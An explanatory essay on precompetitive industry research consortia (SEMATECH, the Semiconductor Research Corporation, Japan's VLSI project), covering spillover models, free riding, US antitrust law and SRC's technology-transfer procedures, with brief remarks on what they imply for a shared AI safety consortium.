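# Precompetitive industry research consortia: SEMATECH, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the case for a shared AI safety consortium

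## What a precompetitive consortium is and when rivals gain from one

A research consortium is an organisation through which several firms jointly pay for, steer and share research. Competing members usually limit the shared work to precompetitive research, meaning research whose results rivals are willing to share because they compete on what each builds from them. The American chip industry has run such bodies since 1982, when a group of companies founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) to fund university research. In 1987 and 1988 fourteen chip manufacturers formed SEMATECH (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve their manufacturing, and the US Defense Department agreed to pay half of its budget. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have also had a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has a fund for safety research.

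A firm that joins a consortium pays for knowledge that its competitors will also have. Whether joining makes sense depends mostly on how much of that knowledge the competitors would have got anyway and how closely the firms compete.

### Making a chip, and why the knowledge leaks

A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It coats the wafer, prints a pattern on it, etches material away, bakes it, and then does much the same again with the next pattern. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that the sequence takes more than a hundred steps and that an average factory in 1997 used about 40 types of machine, priced from $100,000 to $7 million each. A new factory then cost at least $1 billion. An executive quoted in the paper expected it to last five years, compared with nearly ten for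 the $100 million factories of the mid-1980s.

Device makers such as Intel and Texas Instruments manufacture chips on machines they buy from equipment suppliers. The two groups depend on each other more than buyers and sellers usually do, because engineers master many of the manufacturing steps by experiment, without a full scientific explanation of why they work, and a step that works on one machine or in one factory can be hard to repeat elsewhere. So device makers often help pay for their suppliers' development work. One American device maker told Ham and colleagues that it had paid about 20 percent of the $15 million cost of a failed equipment modification and supplied nearly 40 percent of the 14,000-odd engineering hours.

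This knowledge spreads to other firms even though it is expensive to acquire. Engineers change employers, competitors take finished chips apart, and a supplier that has improved a machine with one customer's help can sell the better machine to that customer's rivals. Economists use the term spillover for the part of a firm's research benefit that reaches other firms without payment. They write it as β, which runs from 0 (none of the benefit) to 1 (all of it).

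Patents do little to stop the leak. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, reproduce survey scores for how well patents protect a new manufacturing process, on a scale from 1 to 7. Drugs score 4.9, chemicals 4.6 and semiconductors 3.1. But the economist Merton Peck, whose work they also discuss, argued that chip and computer firms protect themselves by keeping secrets, reaching the market first and learning by doing. The β of chip making is therefore probably lower than the patent scores suggest, and it must differ a good deal from one kind of knowledge to another.

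### Who decides what is precompetitive

Katz and Ordover describe precompetitive research as work that produces knowledge in a form that cannot be marketed, but that each recipient can turn into its own products and processes. In practice, firms draw the line according to what they can let a rival see without too much harm to themselves, rather than whether the research is basic or applied.

Japan's VLSI (very large scale integration) chip project of 1976 to 1979 had trouble getting started because each of its five companies feared losing proprietary knowledge. The organisers ranked the work by its distance from the market. They put the most distant projects into new cooperative laboratories, gave the nearer ones to two existing joint laboratories, and left chip design to each company's own production lines.

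SEMATECH fits badly on a scale from basic to applied research, which that ranking still resembles a little. Its device makers were reluctant to share their manufacturing processes and turned instead to improving their suppliers' machines. Those machines were commercial products, so the research was about as applied as research gets. The device makers could still work on it together because they didn't sell machines. But the same research was central to the suppliers' business, and Ham and colleagues report considerable worry among them about proprietary information leaking. Research is therefore precompetitive for a particular set of firms, and a project that is harmless to one set can be dangerous to another.

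Safety and environmental research often falls on the harmless side, because a firm can gain a lot from solving such problems without taking customers from its rivals. Katz and Ordover found that many of the 159 research ventures that firms had registered with the US authorities by the end of 1989 concerned safety, the environment or some government requirement. But rivals can also cooperate to delay a technology that none of them wants. US car makers allegedly used an earlier joint effort, the "Smog Project", to hold back research on controlling exhaust emissions.

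Cooperation is horizontal when it is among direct rivals, such as two device makers, and vertical when it is between firms and their suppliers. One firm's progress usually hurts its rivals and helps the firms it trades with. Katz and Ordover conclude that if no research results leak to other firms, rivals who set their research budgets together will tend to cut them, while firms whose products complement each other will tend to raise them. The rivals cut because each now counts the customers it would take from the other as a loss. A consortium of direct rivals can still run vertical projects, as the large chip consortia mostly have.

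### Coordinating budgets and sharing results

Firms have two distinct motives for cooperating, which Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call coordination and information sharing.

A firm that sets its research budget alone counts only its own gain and ignores the benefits that spill over to others. If firms coordinate their budgets, they can count those benefits too, and all of them may earn more.

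Sharing information saves money by avoiding duplicate research, even when no knowledge leaks between firms. Suppose fourteen firms each spend $1 million on the same set of experiments. If they run the experiments once and share the results, they save $13 million and each firm knows as much as before. Total research spending falls, as intended. Flamm and Wang therefore argue that a drop in members' research budgets need not mean that a consortium has failed or held back research.

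Firms could in principle get the same saving by licensing results to one another after the research is done. Katz and Ordover argue that models which ignore licensing give consortia too much credit, and in some of the cases they work through, licensing spreads an invention more widely than a joint venture would. But licensing works badly where secrecy is the main protection, because buyers want to see a secret before paying for it and no longer need to pay once they have seen it. An agreement made before the research begins avoids this problem, because the partners need only check that everyone has put in money. Chip manufacturing fits this description fairly well, and the difficulty of licensing secrets is a better argument for consortia there than spillover alone.

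### A worked example with two firms

The standard model of coordination comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. If together they make Q units, the price is a − bQ. Without research each unit costs A to make. Research brings that down, and some of the rival's research helps too:

unit cost = A − x(own) − βx(rival)

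An amount x of research costs a firm γx²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose x and then choose how much to produce. They always compete in the production stage.

The result depends on how one firm's research affects the other's sales. In a market like this, a firm's output rises by two steps for every unit cut from its own cost and falls by one step for every unit cut from its rival's. Suppose one firm's research cuts its own cost by x and, because some of the research leaks, cuts its rival's by βx. Its own output then changes by (2 − β)x steps and its rival's by (2β − 1)x steps, so the rival loses if β is below one half and gains if β is above it.

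A firm acting alone looks only at its own 2 − β. Firms maximising their joint profit add the two effects together, and (2 − β) + (2β − 1) comes to 1 + β. Working out the best level of research in each case gives:

separate: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

They differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. These terms are equal at β = 0.5, so joint research is larger when β is above 0.5 and smaller when it is below.

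If a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the first term in each denominator is 9 and the cost of research is x². At β = 0.2, a firm acting alone does 18/6.84 = 2.63 units of research, and a firm in the joint scheme does 12/7.56 = 1.59.

| Spillover β | Who sets research | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | each firm | 2.63 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 12.31 |
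| 0.2 | jointly | 1.59 | 1.90 | 7.94 | 13.23 |
| 0.5 | either | 2.22 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 14.81 |
| 0.8 | each firm | 1.75 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | jointly | 3.13 | 5.63 | 10.42 | 17.36 |

At β = 0.8, cooperation benefits both the firms and their customers. The firms nearly double their research, costs fall much further, and customers get more output at a lower price. At β = 0.2 the firms also earn more by cooperating, but they do so by no longer trying to outdo each other in research. Research drops by two fifths, output shrinks and the price rises. Rivals want to cooperate on research in both cases, so in this model their willingness is no evidence that the public gains.

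d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also let the firms go further and fix their output together. At β = 0.8 that raises research again, to 3.78 with these numbers, because firms that no longer compete on sales keep more of what the research earns. But output falls to 8.40, which is less than if they had never cooperated on anything. Among these arrangements customers do best when the firms cooperate on research and then fight over sales, which is more or less what the word "precompetitive" promises.

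In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, a 1990 correction published under the original title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin linked the spillover rate β to the kind of research, the kind of product and the contract between the firms. They expected generic, precompetitive results to leak more than the results of specific development work. They also noted that an agreement itself changes β, which can reach 1 within a group that runs one integrated laboratory. Katz (1986) had already reached a compatible conclusion in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*. In his model, industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when the firms do not compete fiercely on products, when research would leak even without an agreement, when a high degree of sharing is feasible, and when the subject is basic research.

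The condition about fierce competition matters more than the two-firm example suggests, because the firms in that example choose quantities and keep a decent margin. Katz and Ordover consider the opposite extreme, in which firms sell identical goods and undercut one another until price equals cost. Any saving that all the firms share then goes to customers, so no firm has a reason to pay for it. How close a real industry is to that extreme is an empirical question.

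### Free riding and the decision to join

The model assumes that the firms keep to an agreed research level, but each has a reason to break the agreement. When β = 0.8, both promise a level of 3.13. If one firm quietly does 1.88 instead, its best choice if its partner keeps its word, its profit rises from 17.36 to 18.65. The partner earns 14.84, less than the 16.16 it would have earned with no agreement. If both firms reason this way, they return to the no-agreement outcome. Benefiting from shared research while contributing little or nothing to it is called free riding.

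Sharing results increases the temptation to free-ride unless the firms also fix their contributions. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares four arrangements, in which firms work separately, coordinate budgets without sharing results, share everything but choose their own contributions, or share everything and set contributions together. It measures effective research, which is a firm's own work plus what reaches it from the others. According to Flamm and Wang's summary, effective research is highest when firms share everything and agree on contributions, and lowest when they share everything but contribute voluntarily. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) adds that sharing and coordinating together bring lower prices and higher profits than either does alone.

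In the two-firm formulas, separate firms at β = 0.2 each do 2.63 units of research, and unit cost falls by 3.16. If they pool all their results, which sets β to 1, but still choose their own budgets, each cuts its research to 1.43 units and unit cost falls by only 2.86. If they also set budgets together, each does 4 units and unit cost falls by 8. The bottom of the ranking depends on how one models spillover. In this version, firms at β = 0.2 that coordinate budgets without sharing results do worst, with unit cost falling by 1.90. On this evidence, a consortium that opens its results to all members and lets each decide what to pay is badly designed.

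Binding dues stop members from free riding, but they don't affect firms that never join. Suppose ten firms consider a project that costs 100, with dues of 10 each. The project is worth 30 to a member, and enough of the results leak out that it is worth 24 to an outsider. Joining adds only 6 to what a firm would get by staying out, which is less than the dues, so each firm does better to stay out and let the others go ahead. No firm joins, and a project worth 300 in total does not happen.

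Voluntary membership works only if the benefit a firm gains by joining, beyond what it would get as an outsider, exceeds its dues. In the example, this could happen in several ways. If a government pays half the cost, dues fall to 5 and joining is worth it. If members get the results earlier or understand them better, so that an outsider gets only 15, joining adds 15, which exceeds the full dues of 10. A firm will also join if it believes the project will collapse without it, since it would then get 30 by joining and nothing by staying out. This last incentive works best when there are only a few large firms.

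Spillover makes a coordinated research budget more valuable, but it also lets firms benefit without joining the consortium. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* (Atallah, 2005) finds that a firm whose own research leaks little, while its competitor's leaks a lot, prefers competing to joining a venture with full sharing and joint budgets, since it already learns most of what its competitor knows. An industry leader that is good at keeping secrets may therefore have the least reason to join, even if it is the member the consortium most wants.

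In the 1980s many American commentators blamed antitrust law for the shortage of joint research. Katz and Ordover doubted this, citing the recent collapse of U.S. Memories, a planned joint venture to manufacture memory chips. The venture collapsed because many of the leading computer firms preferred to keep buying from their existing suppliers, not because of antitrust law.

### What the models leave out

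d'Aspremont and Jacquemin admitted that their model ignores many crucial aspects of research, and Flamm and Wang list the omissions that matter most for a body like SEMATECH. The models generally assume that every firm in the industry joins, whereas SEMATECH had members and non-members selling against each other. They have no government subsidy, and SEMATECH had one for about its first eight years. They also treat β as a fixed fact about the industry. A consortium that brings rivals' engineers together may raise the spillover from the private research that members do at home, which none of them agreed to share.

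The hardest assumption to defend is that shared research replaces in-house research one for one, which would mean that sharing must reduce total spending. Flamm and Wang show that sharing can easily increase it. Suppose two companies must each complete the same preliminary projects before starting on a product of their own. The preliminary work costs 60, each company's own project costs 50, and each product would earn 100. Alone, each company would have to spend 110, so neither goes ahead. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 30 plus 50, and both go ahead. Total research spending rises from zero to 160, even though no research has leaked and the companies have coordinated only the preliminary work.

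*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a later model in which firms do both kinds of research at the same time. In this model the two kinds reinforce each other, and with two firms the cooperative share of the total is between 20 and 80 percent and rises with spillover. If chip companies work more like this, a member's research budget could rise or fall after it joins, and neither change by itself would show whether the consortium was doing any good.

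## 1976 to 1986: Japan's chip project, the founding of the Semiconductor Research Corporation and a new antitrust law

In the early 1970s American firms dominated the chip industry and saw little reason to pool their research. In 1982 they set up a joint research body, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, and in 1984 Congress changed the antitrust law to encourage more such bodies. Japanese competition in memory chips was a major reason for both steps.

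### How American firms lost the memory market

The product was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM does much the same job as another's, so makers compete on price and reliability, which depend mostly on manufacturing. Each generation stores four times as many bits as the last. *Computers and Semiconductors* (Langlois 2019) reproduces the highest share that Japanese firms reached in each generation, excluding the many chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves. American firms' share, calculated as the remainder, fell from 95 percent of the 1K generation to 2 percent of the 4M generation.

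| Memory chip | Highest Japanese share |
|---|---|
| 1K | 5% |
| 4K | 17% |
| 16K | 41% |
| 64K | 71% |
| 256K | 92% |
| 1M | 96% |
| 4M | 98% |

Langlois attributes the first large Japanese gain partly to American bad luck. A recession delayed American firms' expansion into the 16K chip, which appeared in 1976, and the three leading makers ran into production problems. By mid-1979 Japanese producers had 42 percent of the market. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the share of the US DRAM market held by American companies that made chips for sale fell from 100 percent in 1975 to 5 percent in 1986. Their share across all kinds of chips fell much less, from 60 percent in 1975 to less than half in 1985.

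Memory made up at most 30 percent of the market for integrated circuits, but many people in the industry thought of DRAMs as "technology drivers", the product on which a firm learned to pack more transistors onto a chip. They expected a firm that stopped making DRAMs to fall behind in everything else. American firms came back in the 1990s with microprocessors after mostly abandoning memory, but nobody could count on that in 1980.

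Political tension rose before most of the losses happened. Gresser (1980), in a study of Japanese industrial policy, described a February 1978 *Fortune* article about Japanese spies in Silicon Valley, congressional hearings in 1978 and 1979, and a feeling that a trade war was close. Much of the suspicion focused on a research project that five Japanese companies had begun in 1976 with government money.

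### The VLSI Project

Japan's project grew out of alarm over rumours in 1975 that IBM would launch a "future system", a computer using VLSI chips, by 1980 at the latest. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, traces the idea of a joint laboratory to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The computer makers opposed it, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had doubts because it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs in 1971 and the partners had barely cooperated. The companies gave in because they wanted the subsidy.

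Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in the project. The plan left out Oki, which was in financial trouble, and consumer electronics firms such as Sony and Sharp. Over four years the project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which 30 billion came from the government as interest-free loans. Japan's telephone monopoly, NTT, ran a parallel programme.

It is hard to say how much extra research this money paid for. Sakakibara estimates that the yearly budget was two or three times what the five companies could have spent on chip research themselves. But Sigurdson (2004) estimates in *VLSI Revisited* that in the early years the project added research money worth 3 to 4 percent of Japanese companies' chip sales. Both can be true only if the companies had been spending very little before. The chairman of Texas Instruments was unimpressed by the sum and said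 his company could and did spend as much alone.

About 100 researchers worked in the joint laboratory, in a wing of NEC's research centre at Kawasaki. The companies argued for half a year over the site, and the organisers gave the laboratory its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from being next door. Choosing the research topics took about a year. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a MITI laboratory, ran the joint laboratory. He listed the researchers he wanted, asked the companies to lend them, and divided them into six teams, each with people from different companies. Three teams worked on new ways of printing finer patterns on silicon, mainly with electron beams. The other three worked on silicon crystals, processing, and testing.

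The managing director, a retired MITI official called Masato Nebashi, looked after relations between the researchers and said that what he mostly did for four years was drink with them. He also left the companies to evaluate their own people, because he thought that researchers who felt cut off from their employers would not cooperate. Some of the topics, such as the warping of wafers, affected all six teams and forced them to talk to one another. (IBM's Japanese subsidiary later hired Nebashi.)

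By March 1980 the project had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines a micrometre wide or less, and had worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. It had also produced more than a thousand patent applications. Sixteen percent of them had inventors from different companies, a share Tarui thought respectable given that the companies were rivals.

### How much the project contributed

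Sigurdson describes a consensus that the project was an exceptional success and that it raised the manufacturing technology of all five members. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, wrote in 2003 that the programme had helped bring Japanese producers to the forefront within a few years. The table above fits this view reasonably well, since Japan's share jumped in the 64K and 256K generations, after the project ended. The earlier jump in 16K chips fits less well, because Japanese firms made most of that gain before the project reported its results.

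In a revisionist account that Langlois summarises, the economist Martin Fransman found that the companies vehemently opposed the joint laboratory and accepted it to get subsidies for their own research. Only 15 to 20 percent of the budget went to joint laboratories, and the companies spent the rest in-house. If so, the project was mostly an ordinary subsidy to five firms, and the consortium was a small part of it.

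The small consortium may still have been useful. Sakakibara reports that the joint laboratory's researchers filed about half of the patent applications. If they had a fifth of the money or less, they filed at least four times as many per yen as the company laboratories. Patent counts are a crude measure, though, and companies had good reason to keep the best results from their own laboratories secret.

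The organisers' main technical assumption, that by the 1980s chip makers would need electron beams to print fine enough patterns, was wrong. Engineers kept improving the older optical method, which shines light through a patterned mask, and this made a replacement less urgent. According to Langlois's summary, the economist Kenneth Flamm nevertheless finds the project's contribution in optical machines, through the skills that suppliers such as Nikon and Canon gained. Nikon introduced its first wafer stepper, a machine that prints a pattern across a wafer one patch at a time, in 1980, when the American firm GCA still had about 90 percent of that market.

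The suppliers' gain was partly a by-product. Nikon and Canon delivered equipment for a fee, and the project deliberately kept its results from them. Sakakibara notes that between a quarter and a third of the money went on American machines. Still, the foreign share of the Japanese equipment market fell from 70 or 80 percent at the start of the project to about 50 percent in 1980. Sigurdson also quotes company insiders who complain that the project helped *only* the equipment makers and neglected microprocessors and other logic chips. One of the project's defenders and some of its critics therefore agree on who benefited, and the evidence is better for this benefit to suppliers than for the idea that the five rival companies rose to the top through joint invention.

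There were other causes too. Langlois stresses the demand for chips from Japanese makers of consumer electronics, which steered the companies early towards CMOS, the transistor technology that most digital chips now use. The companies were also large and diversified, so they could pay for new factories with money from their other businesses, and they had long experience of mass production and quality control. The government had protected them with tariffs and quotas and by barring most foreign investment. Market shares alone aren't enough to separate the effects of these causes from the project's.

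American firms complained that the project was an unfair subsidy and that it kept its patents closed. In January 1980 MITI announced that American companies could license the patents. *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, describes the quarrel over "targeting", a government's choice of one industry to promote. Sigurdson names American pressure as one reason a planned second stage never happened. By then, Americans were also starting to copy the idea.

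### Founding the Semiconductor Research Corporation

The copying fell to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that chip companies had formed in 1977 to deal with shared environmental issues (Rea, Brooks and colleagues, *The Semiconductor Industry*, 1997). In 1981 it began organising a research cooperative, and SRC was legally established in February 1982. Warren's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* gives much of the credit to Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. Erich Bloch, a vice-president of IBM, became chairman, and Larry Sumney ran SRC from its earliest days.

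Besides competition from Japan, the industry was worried about losing the research and trained people it depended on, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (1985). Competition had pushed companies towards research with a quick payoff, and they often duplicated one another's work. They were also hiring professors and advanced students away from the universities. Noyce compared this to the overgrazing of common land, because each company gained by hiring a professor but all of them lost the graduates that professor would have trained.

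Langlois argues that universities played little part in creating semiconductor technology, in contrast to their large role in computing. The Chip History Center says that when Sumney started, no university taught semiconductors as a discipline and few offered even one course. That is probably too strong, because SRC's first call for proposals drew 166 proposals from 63 universities. Interest was clearly much larger than the funding.

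SRC paid universities to do research under contract rather than building its own laboratory. In the Japanese project, by contrast, universities had almost no role. A new central laboratory would have hired from the same small pool of experts, whereas university contracts paid for research and trained students. The contracts also avoided some of the disputes that had held up the Japanese laboratory, because no member had to host the work or send its engineers to work beside a competitor's. Another group of American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint venture with 20 owners that started work in January 1983 and did its own research.

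SRC's budget was $6 million in 1982, $10 million in 1983 and over $15 million in 1984, far less than the roughly $72 million a year that Japan's project had spent. Fees started at $60,000 a year and rose with the value of the chips a company sold or bought, but every member had the same rights whatever it paid. Membership grew from 10 companies to 40 by September 1984. Members included device makers such as Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, as well as equipment suppliers and large chip buyers such as General Motors.

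Eight universities won contracts in the first year. By May 1984 SRC was supporting 125 faculty and research staff and 202 graduate students at 34 universities. It tried to spread the money around the country, but Cornell, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together held about 44 percent of the funding in January 1985.

Bloch estimated that the whole industry spent $35 to $50 million a year on basic research. SRC had about $12 million for universities in 1984, equal to a quarter to a third of that. Bloch also told a Senate committee that a tax credit for research had been an important factor in the decision to go ahead, so the government was paying part of the cost even though industry had started SRC.

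The universities owned the patents and the results circulated freely, so companies may have had an incentive to free-ride. But only members got a say in the choice of topics, licence rights, early contact with students they might hire, and several ways of bringing the results into their own companies. By 1985 the research had led to only one patent. SRC's own spokesmen pointed to the growing membership and the founding companies' renewals as at least an interim sign of success.

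### The National Cooperative Research Act

SRC's founders went ahead while antitrust law still worried many companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", so a plaintiff need only prove that the agreement existed. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A genuine research venture would probably have come under the rule of reason even before 1984, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee that.

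That uncertainty was a financial risk because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally collects three times the loss, plus legal fees, and can collect the whole amount from any one defendant. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant who had paid could not make the others contribute. If ten companies with equal shares in a venture caused a $10 million loss, any one of them might therefore have had to pay $30 million.

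Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures, registered or not, under the rule of reason, taking into account their effects on competition in research.

The limit on damages does depend on registration. To qualify, the members must, within 90 days of signing their agreement, tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a notice but does not approve the venture. If a court later finds against the members for conduct that the notice covered, they owe the actual loss, with interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. In the example, damages fall from $30 million to $10 million. The Act also lets defendants recover their legal fees from a plaintiff who sues frivolously.

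A registered venture still breaks the law if it does more harm than good to competition, and the government can still take it to court. The Act's protection also doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. Nor does it cover agreements about marketing or agreements that restrict what members do with inventions they made elsewhere. The same limits would apply to AI developers who registered a safety venture. These limits draw a line between research and sales, roughly where the two-firm model would put it. The Act leaves it to judges, applying the rule of reason, to catch rivals who cooperate in order to do less research.

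The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended the protection to joint production, but only if the main factories are in the United States and the controlling companies come from countries that treat American firms fairly. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended it to bodies that write technical standards, but not to the companies that sit on their committees.

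Ham and colleagues count more than 575 ventures that companies had registered under the 1984 Act by the end of 1995, in industries from cars to telecommunications. The count can't show how many of these the Act made possible. Registering costs little and reduces antitrust risk, so even companies that would have gone ahead anyway had good reason to register.

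## From 1982: How the Semiconductor Research Corporation moves university results into member firms

SRC's founders decided to pay universities for research instead of building a laboratory, so the results come from professors and students who do not work for the member companies. SRC's *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program* (2011) gives the fullest description of how SRC moves those results into the companies. SRC wrote it to advise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that was planning to fund industry consortia. SRC had an interest in the outcome and told the agency more than once to favour managers with a track record, so the document is a good guide to SRC's procedures but a weaker one to how well they work.

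### From a list of needs to a contract

A project on packaging (the casing and connections that protect a chip and supply it with power) starts with SRC's members agreeing on a list of problems that matter to several of them and that no company would pay to solve alone. For projects starting in 2025, SRC drew the topics from two industry-wide plans and gave each topic a code.

SRC then asks universities for "white papers", or very short proposals. For SRC's *Packaging (PKG) Call for Research*, announced on 9 April 2024, professors anywhere in the world could submit a single page by 7 May. The page had to state the need they would address, what they could do in three years, how the work would help member companies, and any existing patent that might block it. On 9 July, after members had chosen the best white papers, SRC invited full proposals based on them, due by 6 August. Members would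 then choose the winners, which SRC planned to name on 1 October, and work was to start on 1 January 2025.

The members' own engineers judge the proposals. SRC recommends giving one vote to each organisation that contributes money and aiming for full consensus, so a small member has as much say as Intel. In the packaging call, scientific merit counted most, followed by novelty and impact, the diversity of the students, and environmental sustainability. The researchers' own abilities came last, together with cost and realism. Consensus probably works against a topic that one member badly wants and the others find dull. (Whether it also narrows what professors study is a separate dispute.)

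A winning proposal gets one contract, worth up to $105,000 a year including the university's overheads. SRC's *Hardware Security (HWS) Call for Research* has almost identical terms, so these are probably standard. If twenty companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $5,250 a year. SRC's original fees rose with the size of a company's chip business, so the real shares are likely to differ, but a member can afford many projects that produce nothing useful.

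SRC expects a project to last three years, roughly the time a doctoral student needs for research. That length also lets members redirect about a third of the money each year. But SRC renews the funding one year at a time. If a university has billed for less than 90 percent of the year's money by renewal, SRC deducts the unspent amount from later funding. A professor who is slow to find a student can lose part of the grant.

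SRC has since made its projects larger. Its newest programme, the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium (SPARC), offers $150,000 per project per year for three years, according to Tel Aviv University's *2027 SPARC Solicitation for SRC Projects Program* (2026). Applicants must also find at least 20 percent in cost sharing, which can be equipment or staff time instead of cash.

### Liaisons and yearly reviews

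Once a project is under way, a member's engineer can become one of its industrial liaisons. According to SRC's *How to Join a Project as a Liaison*, the engineer signs up by finding the project on a website and clicking "Join". Liaisons comment on the research as it progresses, mentor the students and pass results to the right people inside the company. Some also help the university get samples or access to equipment that it could not otherwise obtain. In the packaging call, SRC asked professors to hold a call with their liaisons at least every four to eight weeks.

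Liaisons can learn things on these calls that papers leave out. Chip engineers learn many steps by experiment, and a published paper rarely lists everything that failed. A liaison who has followed the work for two years has probably heard about many of the failures.

The main cost is the engineer's time. SRC advises liaisons for its large university centers, which it funds jointly with the US defence research agency DARPA, to follow two to four projects each, and calls ten or more impractical. At the rate of calls in the packaging programme, an engineer with three projects would join 20 to 39 calls a year, besides reading reports and attending reviews. The time spent on a project may well cost the company more than its share of the grant.

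Each year the professors and students present their work to the members in person, and the industry representatives meet among themselves to agree on feedback. The members' experts then assess whether the topic still matters and whether progress is satisfactory. SRC uses these annual reviews to decide whether to renew projects, but its 2011 account gives no figure for how many projects the members have stopped.

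SRC does describe one case of members narrowing a whole field. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which grew out of workshops held between 2003 and 2005, looked for a device to replace the CMOS transistor. Companies compared several dozen candidates on measures they chose, such as speed and energy use, and cut the list to about ten at the end of the first phase. SRC called the comparison "a tool, not a weapon", because the companies wanted to improve all the viable devices at that stage instead of picking a winner. The initiative also refunded a small part of the industry's contributions to companies that lent a full-time researcher to a university, a method SEMATECH used on a larger scale.

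### Early access and licences

Members see results before the public does. Researchers in the packaging programme must send SRC their draft papers at least 60 days before publication, and members can read interim reports and presentations on a website closed to outsiders. Two months is a short lead, since SRC estimates that a discovery usually takes 10 to 12 years to reach a product. The delay probably matters more for patents, because publishing an invention can destroy the right to patent it. SRC therefore lets researchers publish only after they have disclosed anything patentable.

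The university owns any invention its researchers make on their own, and every SRC member gets a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use it. If a member's employee is a co-inventor, the company and the university both own the invention, and the other members still get their licences. SRC pays for the patent application if the members think it worthwhile. If they don't, the university can apply at its own expense.

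Older patents can make such a licence useless. Suppose a professor already holds a patent on a glue and then uses SRC money to invent a way of stacking chips with it. The members could use the stacking method for free, but not the glue it depends on. SRC therefore asks applicants to declare such patents in advance and may refuse to fund a project if the two sides can't agree on how to handle them.

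In return for free use of an invention, members give up the chance to keep it from their rivals. The university can also license it to companies outside SRC. SRC thinks chip makers can accept this because they compete on what they build from the research. It named pharmaceuticals and software as industries where firms often see early university research as valuable only if one company holds it exclusively. AI developers are closer to software companies than to chip makers in this respect, so SRC's licence terms may not suit all of their research. This concern is weaker for safety methods that no company intends to sell.

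### Hiring the students

SRC describes hiring students who have worked on industry-relevant research as "in some sense the most effective form of technology transfer". Someone who has spent three years getting a process to work knows things about it that nobody wrote down, and can apply that knowledge to the employer's problems. SRC tells members' hiring managers which students are about to graduate, and it runs an annual conference, TECHCON, where students present their work to engineers and recruiters. Liaisons have an advantage in hiring because they have already seen the students work.

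Members don't hire all of these students. SRC reported in 2011 that about two thirds took a job with a member company or in academia. It didn't report the two groups separately, so the members' share was below two thirds, possibly far below. Students are free to work for anyone, including companies that pay SRC nothing. Some of those who become professors later win SRC funding, which keeps them in touch with the members.

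Each member company gets few recruits. An undated profile of SRC in GrantForward, a database of research grants, puts the number of students at more than 1,200. If they stay four years on average, about 300 leave each year. Two thirds of 300 is 200, or ten for each of twenty members, and the true number must be lower because some of the 200 stay in universities. A large manufacturer needs far more engineers than that, so these recruits must be valuable mostly because they are specialised.

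SRC said in *Semiconductor Research Corporation unveils 2024 Call for Research, $13.8M in Funding Opportunities* (2024) that its programmes had prepared 20 percent of all semiconductor PhDs in the United States. Some of those students would have studied chips anyway with other funding, and SRC doesn't estimate how many. But a larger pool of graduates helps every member, including those that hire few of SRC's students. This was part of what Noyce wanted, because he worried that companies were using up the universities' supply of trained people.

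SRC's support for undergraduates has been less consistent. According to the University of Illinois' *SRC Undergraduate Research Program*, SRC did not offer that programme in 2025–26, and the university did not know whether it would return. Intel and SRC have meanwhile invited universities to run scholarship and fellowship programmes for master's and doctoral students, starting from 2026.

### A member that sends no liaison

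Instead of appointing a liaison, a company can "follow" a project as a viewer, according to SRC's *What is the difference between a Liaison and a Viewer*. Viewers can keep up with a project's progress but don't take an active part. A company that only follows projects still gets most of what its fees formally pay for.

| | Liaison | Viewer | Firm outside SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and papers before publication | yes | yes | no |
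| Royalty-free licence for the company | yes | yes | no, must ask the university |
| Shared project notebook | can edit | can comment | no |
| Research meetings at the DARPA-funded centers | yes | no | no |
| Annual reviews at those centers | yes | yes | no |
| Hiring students | yes, after working with them | yes, from SRC's catalogue | yes, without the catalogue |

The viewer's company loses regular contact with the students and the chance to steer the work. It also depends on someone noticing a useful report and understanding it well enough to act. Economists call a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. A company with a strong laboratory in the same field might do quite well as a viewer, but one without may get little more than documents, a licence it doesn't use and a list of people to interview.

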